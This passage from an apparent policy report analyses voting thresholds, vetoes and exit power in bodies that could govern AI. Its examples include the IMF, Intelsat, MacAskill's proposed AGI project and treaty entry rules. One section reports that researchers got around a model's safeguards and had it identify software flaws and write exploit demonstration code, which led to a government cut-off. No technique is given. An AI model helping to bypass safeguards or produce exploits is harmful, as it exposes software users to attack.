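| 52, 20 | 72 | 52 and 20 |
| 52, 15 | 67 | 52 and 15 |
| 52, 20, 15 | 87 | 52 |
| 52, 20, 13 | 85 | 52 and 20 |
| 52, 15, 13 | 80 | 52 and 15 |
| All four | 100 | 52 |

The member with 52 votes is critical six times, the members with 20 and 15 twice each, and the member with 13 never. That makes ten in all, so their shares of power are 60%, 20%, 20% and 0%.

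These shares change a lot with the threshold, even when nobody's votes change.

| Votes needed | Member with 52 | Member with 20 | Member with 15 | Member with 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 65 | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 67 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 85 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The smallest member has a tenth of the power if the threshold is 65 and none if it is 67. Petróczy therefore advises governments to negotiate over the threshold as well as their votes.

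### The American veto at the IMF

The IMF lends to countries in financial trouble and has 191 members. A member's votes depend mostly on its quota, the sum it contributes, which roughly follows the size of its economy. According to Petróczy, the United States has 16.49% of the votes, Japan 6.14% and China 6.08%.

Most IMF decisions need a simple majority, but amending the charter or changing the quotas takes 85% of the votes. The United States can block these changes alone because the other 190 members together have only 83.51%. Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* describes this as a veto over major policy decisions, and no other country has one. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa hold 14.15% in total, slightly too little to block a change even if they all vote together.

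The Banzhaf index reflects this veto poorly. Petróczy calculates that the United States has 23.26% of the power when decisions need 50% of the votes, but only 2.91% when they need 85%. Japan, China and Germany also score 2.91% at the higher threshold, although none of them can block a decision alone.

This happens because the index treats all coalitions as equally likely. Most coalitions that reach 85% barely do so, and losing almost any large member would make them fail. The United States is critical to every winning coalition, but Brazil, with 2.22% of the votes, is critical to about 89% of them. A government that wants to know whether it has a veto can more simply check whether the other members could reach the threshold without it.

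The United States would lose its veto if its share of the votes fell to 15%, but it can prevent that, because changing the quotas takes 85% of the votes. Forethought reports that this requirement is holding up changes that would give China and Europe more votes.

A higher voting threshold makes decisions harder to pass. Petróczy finds that about half of all possible coalitions can pass a decision at a threshold of 50%, but only a fifth can at 60%. She recommends 58% or 60% because each member's power would then most closely match its share of the votes. The United States would probably reject this because it would lose its veto.

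The United States has a veto in some parts of the World Bank but not in others. The first two columns of figures below come from the World Bank's *United States* and Forethought's overview of voting rules.

| Part of the World Bank | American share of votes | Votes needed to amend its charter | Can the United States block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main lending arm (IBRD) | 16.05% | 85% | Yes |
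| Arm that invests in private companies (IFC) | 16.96% | 85% | Yes |
| Fund for the poorest countries (IDA) | 9.56% | 80% | No |

An AI body could copy the IMF and give the United States a veto with only a sixth of the votes. Other governments might find that easier to accept than an American majority. They would still need American consent to tighten a standard, but the United States could not pass one alone.

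### Intelsat

Intelsat was an international organisation that built and ran the first global communications satellite system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the system alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to allow ground stations. It kept the talks out of the UN, partly because it expected developing countries to demand one vote per state.

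The founding treaty, the 1964 *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), gave each member votes equal to its percentage of the investment. The negotiators had based these percentages on estimates of international telephone traffic. The United States had 61%, fifteen European members had 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5%. A private company, COMSAT, held the American share and managed the system.

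With 61% of the votes, the United States could win any simple majority alone. But for fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and the largest contracts, the winning side needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member held. This threshold was 73.5% at first. The other members had only 39% between them, so the United States could veto these decisions but could not pass them alone. Canada, Australia and Japan could not provide enough votes, so it needed at least four points from Europe.

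If the members still disagreed after 60 days, the margin required for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, fell from 12.5 points to 8.5. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points, so they and the United States could then approve those decisions without Europe.

The Banzhaf index shows how much this changed, if Europe votes as one bloc and Canada, Australia and Japan as another.

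| Bloc | Votes | Power at first | Power after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61 | 50% | 60% |
| Europe | 30.5 | 50% | 20% |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 0% | 20% |

Europe could delay a decision for two months and try to get a better deal, but it could not stop the project. An AI body could use a similar rule for approving tests, where delay may be useful but a permanent deadlock could be dangerous. The rule would be less suitable for approving a model's release, because a determined majority could wait out the delay.

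The treaty capped new members' combined share of the votes at 17%, which limited how far they could dilute the founders' shares. The American share could not fall below 50.6%. The combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan could fall to about 7%, which would no longer have been enough to pass a decision that Europe opposed. Forethought notes that, in practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

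The Europeans had accepted American control in return for a promise to renegotiate. At the 1969 talks, some governments objected to tying votes to use of the system. In *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969), Kuwait's delegates warned that fewer than ten countries would hold more than two thirds of the shares. Under the 1964 figures, the United States and Britain alone held more than two thirds.

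The new treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), took effect in 1973. It tied each member's investment to its actual use of the satellites and capped any member's votes on the governing board at 40%. The other board members shared any votes above the cap equally.

An important decision needed the approval of either at least four board members who together held two thirds of the votes, or all but three members, regardless of their share of the votes. With 40% of the votes, the United States could block the first route alone. To block the second, it needed three other members to refuse as well, so it no longer had a formal veto.

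As other countries used the satellites more, the American share kept falling. By 1996 it was 19%, still the largest among 139 member countries, according to GAO's *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996). Governments privatised Intelsat in 2001.

Intelsat shows that the United States has accepted limits on its power in a strategically important technology, and even gave up a veto. But it gave up that veto after the system was running and its main aims were largely met. It also kept its military satellites separate, which may be much harder with AGI.

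### Counting approvals twice

A body can also protect smaller members by requiring a proposal to pass two counts, one using weighted votes and one giving each member a single vote. The Montreal Protocol's separate majorities of developed and developing countries work similarly.

The European Union weights votes by population. Most laws need the support of 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Three large countries could have enough people to block a law under the population rule, so blocking one also requires at least four states to oppose it. Intelsat's "all except three" rule gave smaller members similar protection.

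A second count can also give a few members much more power to block decisions. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, has a council of 36 states divided into four groups. Decisions need two thirds of the council, so 13 states can block one. A majority in any group can also block a decision, and three of the groups have only four members each, so three states can stop a decision that the other 33 support.

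The United States wanted weighted voting in the Authority and has never joined. Forethought connects these two facts, though opponents in the US Senate also objected to other terms, including the sharing of mining revenue.

Voting weights make no difference when a decision needs unanimity. ITER, an international project to build a fusion reactor, gives the EU about 46% of the votes and six other members, including the United States and China, about 9% each. But its budget, new members and amendments all need every member's consent, so China has as much power over them as the EU does.

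### MacAskill's plan for an AGI project

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), MacAskill proposes a project modelled on Intelsat. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project unless the project gave permission. It would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI.

MacAskill proposes nine founding countries. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. He chose the other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, for their part in making chips. He leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later.

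| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries that comply with the project's rules | 10% |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, and a simple majority would settle most questions. With 52% of the votes, the United States would decide those questions alone. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the intent is for the United States to run the project day to day and for other countries to have real influence over a small number of decisions.

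Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. These decisions include deploying a model, releasing its weights and setting limits on the values and goals that developers train into it.

The United States could block any major decision on the first count, because the other members would have at most 48% of the votes. On the second count, it would be one of nine founders and could not block a decision alone, but any four founders together could, even if they held very little equity. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would have about 0.2%, but its approval would count as much as Germany's.

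Countries outside the founding group could not block anything, because the founders hold 67% of the equity, slightly more than two thirds. Even if China bought the entire 23% on sale and every compliant country voted with it, they would have only 33%.

These vetoes would favour caution in deployment, since a model would stay unreleased until six founders agreed. But the draft treaty also lists enforcement and amendments as major decisions, so if the United States broke the rules, it could use its votes to block any penalty.

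The draft also doesn't explain who decides whether a question is major. If a simple majority decides, the United States could treat a disputed question as an ordinary one and settle it alone. Intelsat's 1973 rules dealt with a similar problem. The board's chairman decided whether a question was substantive or procedural, but two thirds of the board, with one vote each, could overrule him.

### What happens to shares without votes

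Under the draft treaty, companies could buy equity in the project but could not vote, whereas in Intelsat a private company cast the American votes. Votes would be proportional to equity, but the draft doesn't specify whether companies' shares count in the total used to calculate the two-thirds threshold.

This could decide whether the United States needs anyone else's votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares dropped out, 77 points would remain, and the American 52 would be 67.5% of the total. The United States would then pass the first count alone. It would reach two thirds once companies held 22 points.

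If the companies' shares stayed in the total, the United States would still need 14.7 more points. The other countries would have only 25 points between them, so they could block by withholding more than 10.3.

It is also unclear whether the 10% for compliant countries carries votes. The draft lists influence over decisions as an extra benefit for members, which suggests that compliant countries outside the project would receive profits but no votes. The table shows the first count, assuming companies hold the full 23%.

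| Do compliant countries vote? | If shares without votes drop out | If shares without votes stay in |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The United States has 67.5% and passes alone | Others block by withholding more than 10.3 points |
| No | The United States has 77.6% and passes alone | Others block by withholding more than 0.3 points |

In the last case, only the founders' 67% would remain, and the project would need almost all of it. Any founder with more than a third of a percentage point of the vote could block a decision alone. Depending on how the project interprets it, the same draft could make the first count meaningless or give most founders a veto.

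MacAskill's summary gives the United States 52% of the votes as well as 52% of the equity. This fits better with counting the companies' shares in the total, but a treaty would need to say so explicitly. The question would also come up on the first day, because the project would sell the 23% in stages. If unsold shares didn't count, the United States would start with 67.5% of the votes.

The founders' count would still protect the smaller members. If the United States had enough votes to pass the first count alone, a major decision would need its consent and that of any five other founders. By the Banzhaf index, the United States would then have 25% of the voting power and each other founder about 9%, whatever equity they held. But the draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix mentions only the two-thirds share of votes. If governments signed that version and the companies' shares were no longer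 counted, the United States could make every decision alone, including amending the treaty.

### Objections to the plan

The plan would give the United States control of most decisions about a technology that could bring it enormous economic and military power. MacAskill accepts this because he thinks the most likely alternative is American dominance with no international check. He also thinks the United States would refuse a smaller share. In return for accepting some limits, it would share the costs with other countries, attract foreign researchers and get first claim on advanced chips.

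The strength of this argument depends on the alternative. The plan would restrain the United States more than a purely American project would. But it could concentrate power more than having several well-regulated private developers would, which MacAskill counts among his main doubts. He has become more hesitant since first writing the proposal, and Forethought doesn't currently plan to develop it further.

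The American share would also be much harder to reduce than it was at Intelsat. Intelsat tied shares to use, and the American share fell from 61% to 19% in about thirty years. MacAskill's plan fixes it at 52%, though his draft requires a new agreement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. In 1964 the Europeans expected their bargaining position to improve as the American lead shrank. If MacAskill's project succeeded, the American lead might grow instead, which could leave the other members in a weaker position when the new talks began.

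The nine founding countries have about 9% of the world's population. MacAskill calls the group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control. He proposes sharing the benefits more widely than the votes, by giving countries that comply with the rules equity, access to models and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

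Most of these countries would receive little equity. Half of the 10% would be divided equally among countries and half by population, so India and China would each receive about 1%. China would have to stop training frontier models on its own. It could buy more equity, but never enough to block a decision. Unless China expected to lose the race anyway, it would have little reason to accept, and if it declined, the project would not cover the second-largest group of frontier developers.

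The United States would hold a majority of the votes, and it could also leave the project. Half of the project's computing power would be on American soil, and American companies would probably build the models. Once AGI existed, the United States could seize the data centres and ignore the other members' votes. MacAskill proposes two physical safeguards against this.

The first is a set of kill switches in the data centres, for use by the leaders of all nine founding countries. If any leader could shut the project down alone, each founder would have a veto over running it, which is far more power than the voting rules give them. The switches would also create a risk of mistakes. If each government had a 1% chance of using its switch wrongly in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be nearly 9%.

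MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept such switches. He suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. The United States could then keep running the chips it owned, so the other founders could reduce its computing power but not stop it.

The second safeguard is to encrypt the model's weights and divide the key among the founders. With a method called secret sharing, any six of the nine could combine their parts to unlock the weights, while five would learn nothing about the key. Four founders could therefore keep a model locked even if the United States wanted to deploy it.

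This protects weights in storage better than weights in use. To run a model, a data centre has to decrypt its weights, at least inside the chips, so a government that controlled the building might be able to copy them. The engineers who built the model would also know how to train another one. MacAskill proposes this safeguard only if it is technically feasible. If it isn't, the other founders would have to rely mainly on the kill switches to stop the United States from leaving with the model.

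## Blocking from outside the vote: refusal, exit and control of supply

Votes in a joint AGI project would give the United States' partners very little protection if it could leave and take the models with it. Ordinary safety standards have the same weakness, because a state that hosts frontier developers, or controls something they need, can refuse to join, leave later, or threaten to cut off the states that adopt the standard.

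### When a state joins and complies

A state has a reason to join an agreement and follow its rules only if this condition holds:

value of membership + expected penalties for defection > outside option

The value of membership is what the state gains from the other members' restraint and any shared benefits, minus what it loses by complying. Expected penalties are the losses others would impose on it for refusing or cheating, multiplied by the chance they would do so. The outside option is what the state would get on its own, before any penalties.

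Suppose two states are considering a testing standard. The first hosts the leading developer, and the second has no frontier developer. The penalty for refusing is 20 for either state, but the other members use the first state's models and would hesitate to punish it, so the chance of a penalty is 25% for the first state and 90% for the second. The first state's outside option is worth 10, plus 10 for every month of its developer's lead. All the numbers are invented.

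| | Leading state, 3-month lead | Leading state, 5-month lead | State with no frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of membership | 40 | 40 | 15 |
| Expected penalties | 5 | 5 | 18 |
| Outside option | 40 | 60 | 10 |
| Decision | Joins (45 > 40) | Refuses (45 < 60) | Joins (33 > 10) |

The leading state joins only while its lead is shorter than three and a half months. Once the lead reaches five months, the other members have to find at least another 15, either by offering the leading state something or by making the standard weaker and less burdensome to follow. The leading state can therefore change the text without attending a meeting. The second state has no such power, because it would join even without a threat of punishment.

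Other changes can make the leading state more willing to join. If a serious accident convinced it that common testing was worth 60 instead of 40, it would join even with a five-month lead.

The condition also has to hold after a state joins. In February 2019 the United States accused Russia of violating their treaty on intermediate-range missiles and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. The treaty ended that August. Six months is about twice the lead that American AI companies had over the best Chinese open-weight model in December 2026. An AI agreement with a similar notice period could hold back a departing state for longer than its lead lasted, provided the state complied until the period ended.

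### Joining and obeying

Heavy penalties discourage cheating, but they can keep honest developers away if inspectors make mistakes. In an informal 2026 model of this problem, a single developer can join and obey, join and secretly cheat, or stay out for a payoff of zero.

In the model's example, membership is worth 0.80 if the agreement covers and can verify all the world's frontier capacity, and proportionally less if it covers only part. Complying lowers a member's payoff by 0.20. A member that cheats avoids that loss and gains another 0.35, but loses 0.10 by hiding the violation, so cheating is worth 0.45 more than complying before any penalty. The chance of a penalty is 50% for a member that cheats and 6% for an honest one.

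Cheating therefore adds 44 percentage points to the risk of a penalty, so the penalty must exceed 0.45 ÷ 0.44, or about 1.02, to deter it. But too high a penalty would keep honest developers from joining. At 60% coverage, membership is worth 0.48, or 0.28 after the cost of complying, so an honest developer stays out if the penalty exceeds 0.28 ÷ 0.06, or about 4.67. Better detection lowers the minimum penalty, and fewer mistakes raise the maximum.

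Coverage matters just as much. With a penalty of 1.46, the developer joins only if the agreement covers more than 36% of frontier capacity. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If computing power is a fair measure of frontier capacity, an agreement without the United States could cover at most 28%, so in the model no other developer would join. An agreement without China could still cover about 90%.

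The American refusal is less decisive if members get a benefit that doesn't depend on coverage. In the example, a benefit worth 0.07, such as help with security, would make membership worthwhile at 28% coverage.

The model covers only one developer making one decision, with fixed values that don't affect each other. It also assumes that every increase in coverage adds the same value, whereas in practice the first few large members probably matter far more than the last. Its numbers are illustrative, so the 36% threshold is not an estimate for any real agreement.

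### What each state can withhold

| Source of power | States that hold it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting frontier developers | United States, China | Other states can close their markets |
| Chips and chip-making machines | United States, Taiwan, Netherlands, Japan | Smuggling, and China's own production |
| Access to finished models | United States, and China for its closed models | Free open-weight alternatives |
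| A rival developer willing to go faster | China, United States | The rival's computing power |

A government that hosts a developer can refuse to admit inspectors or to pass the law that would make a standard binding. The American government's authority also extends well beyond its territory. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, including data centres abroad.

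Several states control different steps of chip production. According to Stanford HAI (2026), Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. The Dong-Ilbo's opinion column *Who controls access to AI?* (2026) points out that the Netherlands has a seat at every major negotiation on export controls because of ASML's chip-printing machines.

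The smaller suppliers would find it hard to use this power against Washington. Taiwan relies on American military support. A bill introduced in Congress in April 2026 would give allies 150 days to match American controls on chip-making machines. After that, Silicon Canals reports, the United States could act alone under a rule that extends its export law to foreign products made with American technology. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) names the Netherlands and Japan as the allies such legislation is aimed at.

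The United States can already control how foreigners use its chips in other countries. Under a rule of November 16, 2026, exporters need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that will give companies based in China and certain other countries more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) adds that data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences, with exemptions for some American companies, for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, whose governments had no vote on it.

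China can't easily replace the chips that export controls block. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. But smugglers get around the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, though the true number could be less than half or more than twice that.

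Restricting supply also gives the target a reason to develop its own supply. Dutch researcher Sanne van der Lugt, quoted by Euronext, says that American controls "created a business case for Chinese lithography", the process of printing circuits onto chips. According to Verdict, Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese researchers had built a prototype of the kind of machine that only ASML sells. A prototype may be years away from reliable production, but a state that expects to need its control over supply later has a reason to use it sparingly now.

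A state can also undermine a pause by letting its own developers continue. Suppose a company three months ahead pauses for six months while its rival keeps working at the same pace. The rival catches up halfway through and ends the pause three months ahead. A government that wanted to keep its lead would therefore not accept a pause much longer than that lead unless the rival paused too. China could undermine a US pause this way even though Chinese developers are behind, but limited computing power could slow them. Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

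The United States has the same power over China. Chinese developers would have little reason to pause while American companies moved further ahead.

### The June 2026 cut-off

Restrictions on chips usually take months to have much effect because chips already delivered keep working, whereas access to a model that runs on its developer's computers can end the same day.

At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received the US order to bar foreign nationals from both. It reportedly had 90 minutes to respond (Key, 2026, *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*). The two products share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was the public version, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected cybersecurity partners. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the order also affected the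 US National Security Agency, which was using Mythos, because Anthropic had to switch off both products for everyone.

The government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws and reproduced the demonstration. If so, blocking Fable 5 did little to stop attackers from doing the same with other models. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*.

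On June 26 the government let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government early access to its most capable future models, dedicated staff and computing power for joint research, and quick warnings about serious misuse.

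Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit. The R Street Institute, an American think tank quoted by TechCentral, called the order "a standing policy tool" that the government could use against any company that became inconvenient.

The US government cited national security, and the order affected allies and rivals alike. Nothing suggests that the order was meant to influence a vote on standards. But a government that can withdraw a model by letter could threaten to do so if other countries adopted a standard it disliked.

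Some governments that depend on American models concluded that they should depend on them less. The European Commission cited the episode as a reason to strengthen Europe's technological independence. The Dong-A Ilbo's column urged South Korea to build its own models for defence and government, and to design systems that can switch between models from several countries. Key warned that British companies building on American models could fall behind their American rivals if such blocks became common.

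Others want to become harder to exclude. In the House of Lords, Baroness Lloyd said the British government wanted to offer "technologies that no one else can do without". Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for trusted partners to help design controls, so that countries would apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed".

European companies seem to have changed less. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* quotes the researcher Francesca Musiani as saying that most still put performance and rapid adoption ahead of independence. The European Union relies on outside suppliers for over 80% of its key digital products, services and infrastructure, so even a determined policy change would take years.

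For these states, the episode raised the expected penalty for opposing the United States, but it also made access to American suppliers a less reliable reward for joining a US-led body. A government could follow Washington's wishes in the short term while looking for other suppliers.

### Washington's refusal of international control

The American government has repeatedly rejected central international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" such efforts, according to Axios (2025). A year later he told the Security Council that a "global regulator" would not secure a prosperous future, as MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports.

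Kratsios (2026) gave his fullest explanation in New Delhi, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He argued that rules focused on speculative risks discourage competition, protect established companies and keep developing countries out of the AI economy. He warned that centralised control in the name of safety could make tyranny more likely, and that fear could hold AI back as it had nuclear power. He wants governance to be local because people in different countries have different needs.

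The concern about established companies is reasonable, since a large developer can afford expensive tests more easily than a small one. But national tests can also favor large developers, and an international standard could exempt small ones. Kratsios also described joining international efforts as either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of self-determination. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 is neither, since it gives each government useful information but no authority over the other.

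In New Delhi, Kratsios offered countries American technology that they could run within their own borders and under their own control. Four months later, the June order showed how little control those countries had over models running on an American company's computers. An American open-weight model in a local data centre would have kept working, but the most capable American models did not have open weights.

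Competition with China gives Washington another reason to refuse. Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence wins overall, and that the United States was ahead "by a lot". A president who believes this will strongly want to stay outside any agreement that might slow American companies. The benefits other governments can offer, such as shared testing, would probably seem small in comparison.

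The refusal is a de facto veto over bodies open to all states. These bodies can still meet, and the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance despite American opposition, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. But no binding standard will cover the leading developers unless their own government applies it or other states find a way to pressure the companies directly.

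American policy could also change. In March 2024, under President Biden, the United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which was non-binding. A later administration might accept more international governance than Trump's does, though American companies' lead in AI would still give it a strong bargaining position.

### Standards that spread through market access

A government can refuse a standard, but its companies may still follow it so that they can sell in countries that require it. Kratsios said in New Delhi that more than three quarters of the billion people using leading American AI platforms live outside the United States. Together, those users' governments could threaten a large part of the companies' business.

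The European Union's AI Act already works this way. It applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, so American companies must follow it even though the United States had no vote on it. Developers of the most capable models must test them for serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The law allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher.

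Such a rule spreads furthest when a company can't easily comply in only one place. A developer that tests a model for European regulators has tested the same model it sells in America. A rule about who may use the model spreads much less, because the company can apply it only to European customers.

A company can also leave the market. In 2024 Meta withheld some models from the EU, citing uncertainty about its rules. If enough developers did this, European companies might press their own governments to relax the rules. The American government may also apply pressure, for instance through tariffs. In the summer of 2026, while the EU was asking for access to Mythos, a Commission spokesperson said that European legislation was "not up for negotiation".

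The United States could use its own market against China in the same way. Under Demis Hassabis's plan, models from every country would eventually have to pass a test before companies could deploy them in the American market. This requirement would pressure Moonshot or DeepSeek without Beijing's consent, but only if they wanted American customers. It would do little to stop downloads, since no authority can recall a model once its weights are public.

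The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, is an older example from finance. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. If it lists a country as high-risk, foreign banks examine that country's transactions more closely or refuse them. According to TechCentral, Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US Federal Communications Commission, has said that such bodies worked because non-compliance brought real penalties. But the task force also has the backing of the United States and its banking system, and nobody has shown that similar pressure would work against the US government.

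### Treaties that take effect without everyone

A treaty usually takes effect once a set number of states have ratified it, and sometimes those states must also account for a minimum share of the activity it regulates. These thresholds reassure early members that they won't bear the treaty's burdens alone. They also determine whether one state can keep the treaty from taking effect by refusing to ratify it.

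To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 ratifications, including those of developed countries that together produced at least 55% of all developed countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with 36% of those emissions, refused to ratify in 2001. The treaty could then take effect only if Russia, with 17%, joined, which gave Russia a de facto veto. Russia used the delay to bargain, and in May 2004, on the day the EU agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, Vladimir Putin promised to speed up ratification. The treaty took effect in February 2005, but it did not limit American emissions.

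If an AI treaty measured countries' shares by computing power instead of emissions, all countries other than the United States and China would together hold about 18%, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

| Share of computing power required | Without the United States (28% left) | Without China (90% left) | Without both (18% left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Can start | Can start | Can start |
| 25% | Can start | Can start | Cannot start |
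| 55% | Cannot start | Can start | Cannot start |

Copying Kyoto's 55% threshold would give the United States a veto over whether the treaty takes effect. At 25%, the other states could go ahead without the United States, but they would need China, as Kyoto needed Russia. At 15%, neither country could stop the treaty, though its rules might cover few frontier developers.

A treaty that needs only a set number of ratifications to take effect, regardless of which states ratify, removes these vetoes. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, needed 60 ratifications and took effect in 2002 without the United States, China or Russia. An AI treaty could take effect just as easily, but if the main host states stayed out, it would need some other way to influence their companies.

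A treaty's threshold for taking effect could be based on users instead of computing power. States that host at least half the world's users of frontier models could agree to admit only models that had passed a common test, and the treaty would take effect when enough of them had ratified it. If American platforms are a fair guide, the United States has less than a quarter of those users, so it could not stop the treaty from taking effect. It could still order its companies to withhold their models, as it did in June 2026. The companies would then lose most of their users and the treaty's members would lose the best models, so the members' willingness to hold out would depend partly on how good the alternatives were.

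## Bodies whose members are the developers

Developers can adopt a common standard without waiting for a treaty. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on a test for biological-weapons capabilities, it would immediately cover three of the leading laboratories. But the law forbids rival companies from making some promises that governments could freely make to each other.

### What changes when the members are companies

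A company joins a standards body by signing a contract. If it breaks the rules, the body can impose the penalties in the contract, such as a fine or expulsion, and can sue in a national court if the company refuses to pay. This makes a contract easier to enforce than most treaties, but it may also be easier to leave. A company that expects a heavy fine can resign first, unless the contract binds it for some time after it gives notice.

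Directors also have to justify membership to shareholders. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the American law firm Holland & Knight, lists directors' duties among the legal risks of an agreed slowdown. American courts usually give directors wide discretion, so paying for outside tests is unlikely to cause legal trouble, but a long pause that let a rival take the company's customers might. Anthropic and OpenAI have somewhat more freedom because they are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so the company's position depends largely on his.

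Companies merge far more often than states do, and a merger can change who can block a standard. Elon Musk's xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026). Suppose a body has six members with one vote each and adopts standards by a two-thirds majority, so that four votes pass a standard and three refusals block it. If two members merge and keep one vote between them, a standard needs four of the five remaining votes, so two refusals block it. If the merged company keeps both votes, blocking still takes three refusals, but the company needs only one other member to join it.

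Part-ownership raises a similar problem. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, and Amazon and Google's parent company own shares in Anthropic. In a body made up of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, OpenAI might reasonably worry that the other two would vote together, even though Google's stake doesn't let it dictate Anthropic's vote.

A company can also fall behind the frontier and keep its seat. It would then have little to test, and it might vote for rules that slow the leaders down.

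National law overrides whatever the members agree. The American government cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, and no private safety certificate could have preserved that access. A Chinese developer that joined an American body might need the Chinese government's permission before letting foreign evaluators into its offices. Governments that host developers therefore have a de facto veto over a body of companies too.

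### What competition law lets rivals agree

In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds as illegal outright, including price-fixing and many agreements between rivals to produce less. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition, such as a better product.

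Safety is not a separate defence under US antitrust law. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that it had forbidden its members to compete on price because cheap engineering led to dangerous structures. The Court rejected the argument because Congress had chosen competition as the general rule, and only Congress could make exceptions.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, such as those that limit "technical development". An agreement can be exempt if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves enough competition in the market.

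The European Commission has applied these rules to both kinds of agreement. In 1999 it let washing machine makers agree to drop their least efficient models, because this would save electricity and reduce pollution. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. It did not object to the same carmakers' agreement to standardise the filler neck for the cleaning fluid.

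| Agreement between rival AI developers | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A shared test method that anyone may use | Usually lawful under the rule of reason | Usually lawful if participation is open and compliance is voluntary |
| Sharing technical details of attacks and security flaws | Unlikely to raise concerns | Usually lawful if companies leave out commercial plans |
| Common release dates or an agreed slowdown | High risk, because it can count as a limit on output | High risk, because it limits technical development |

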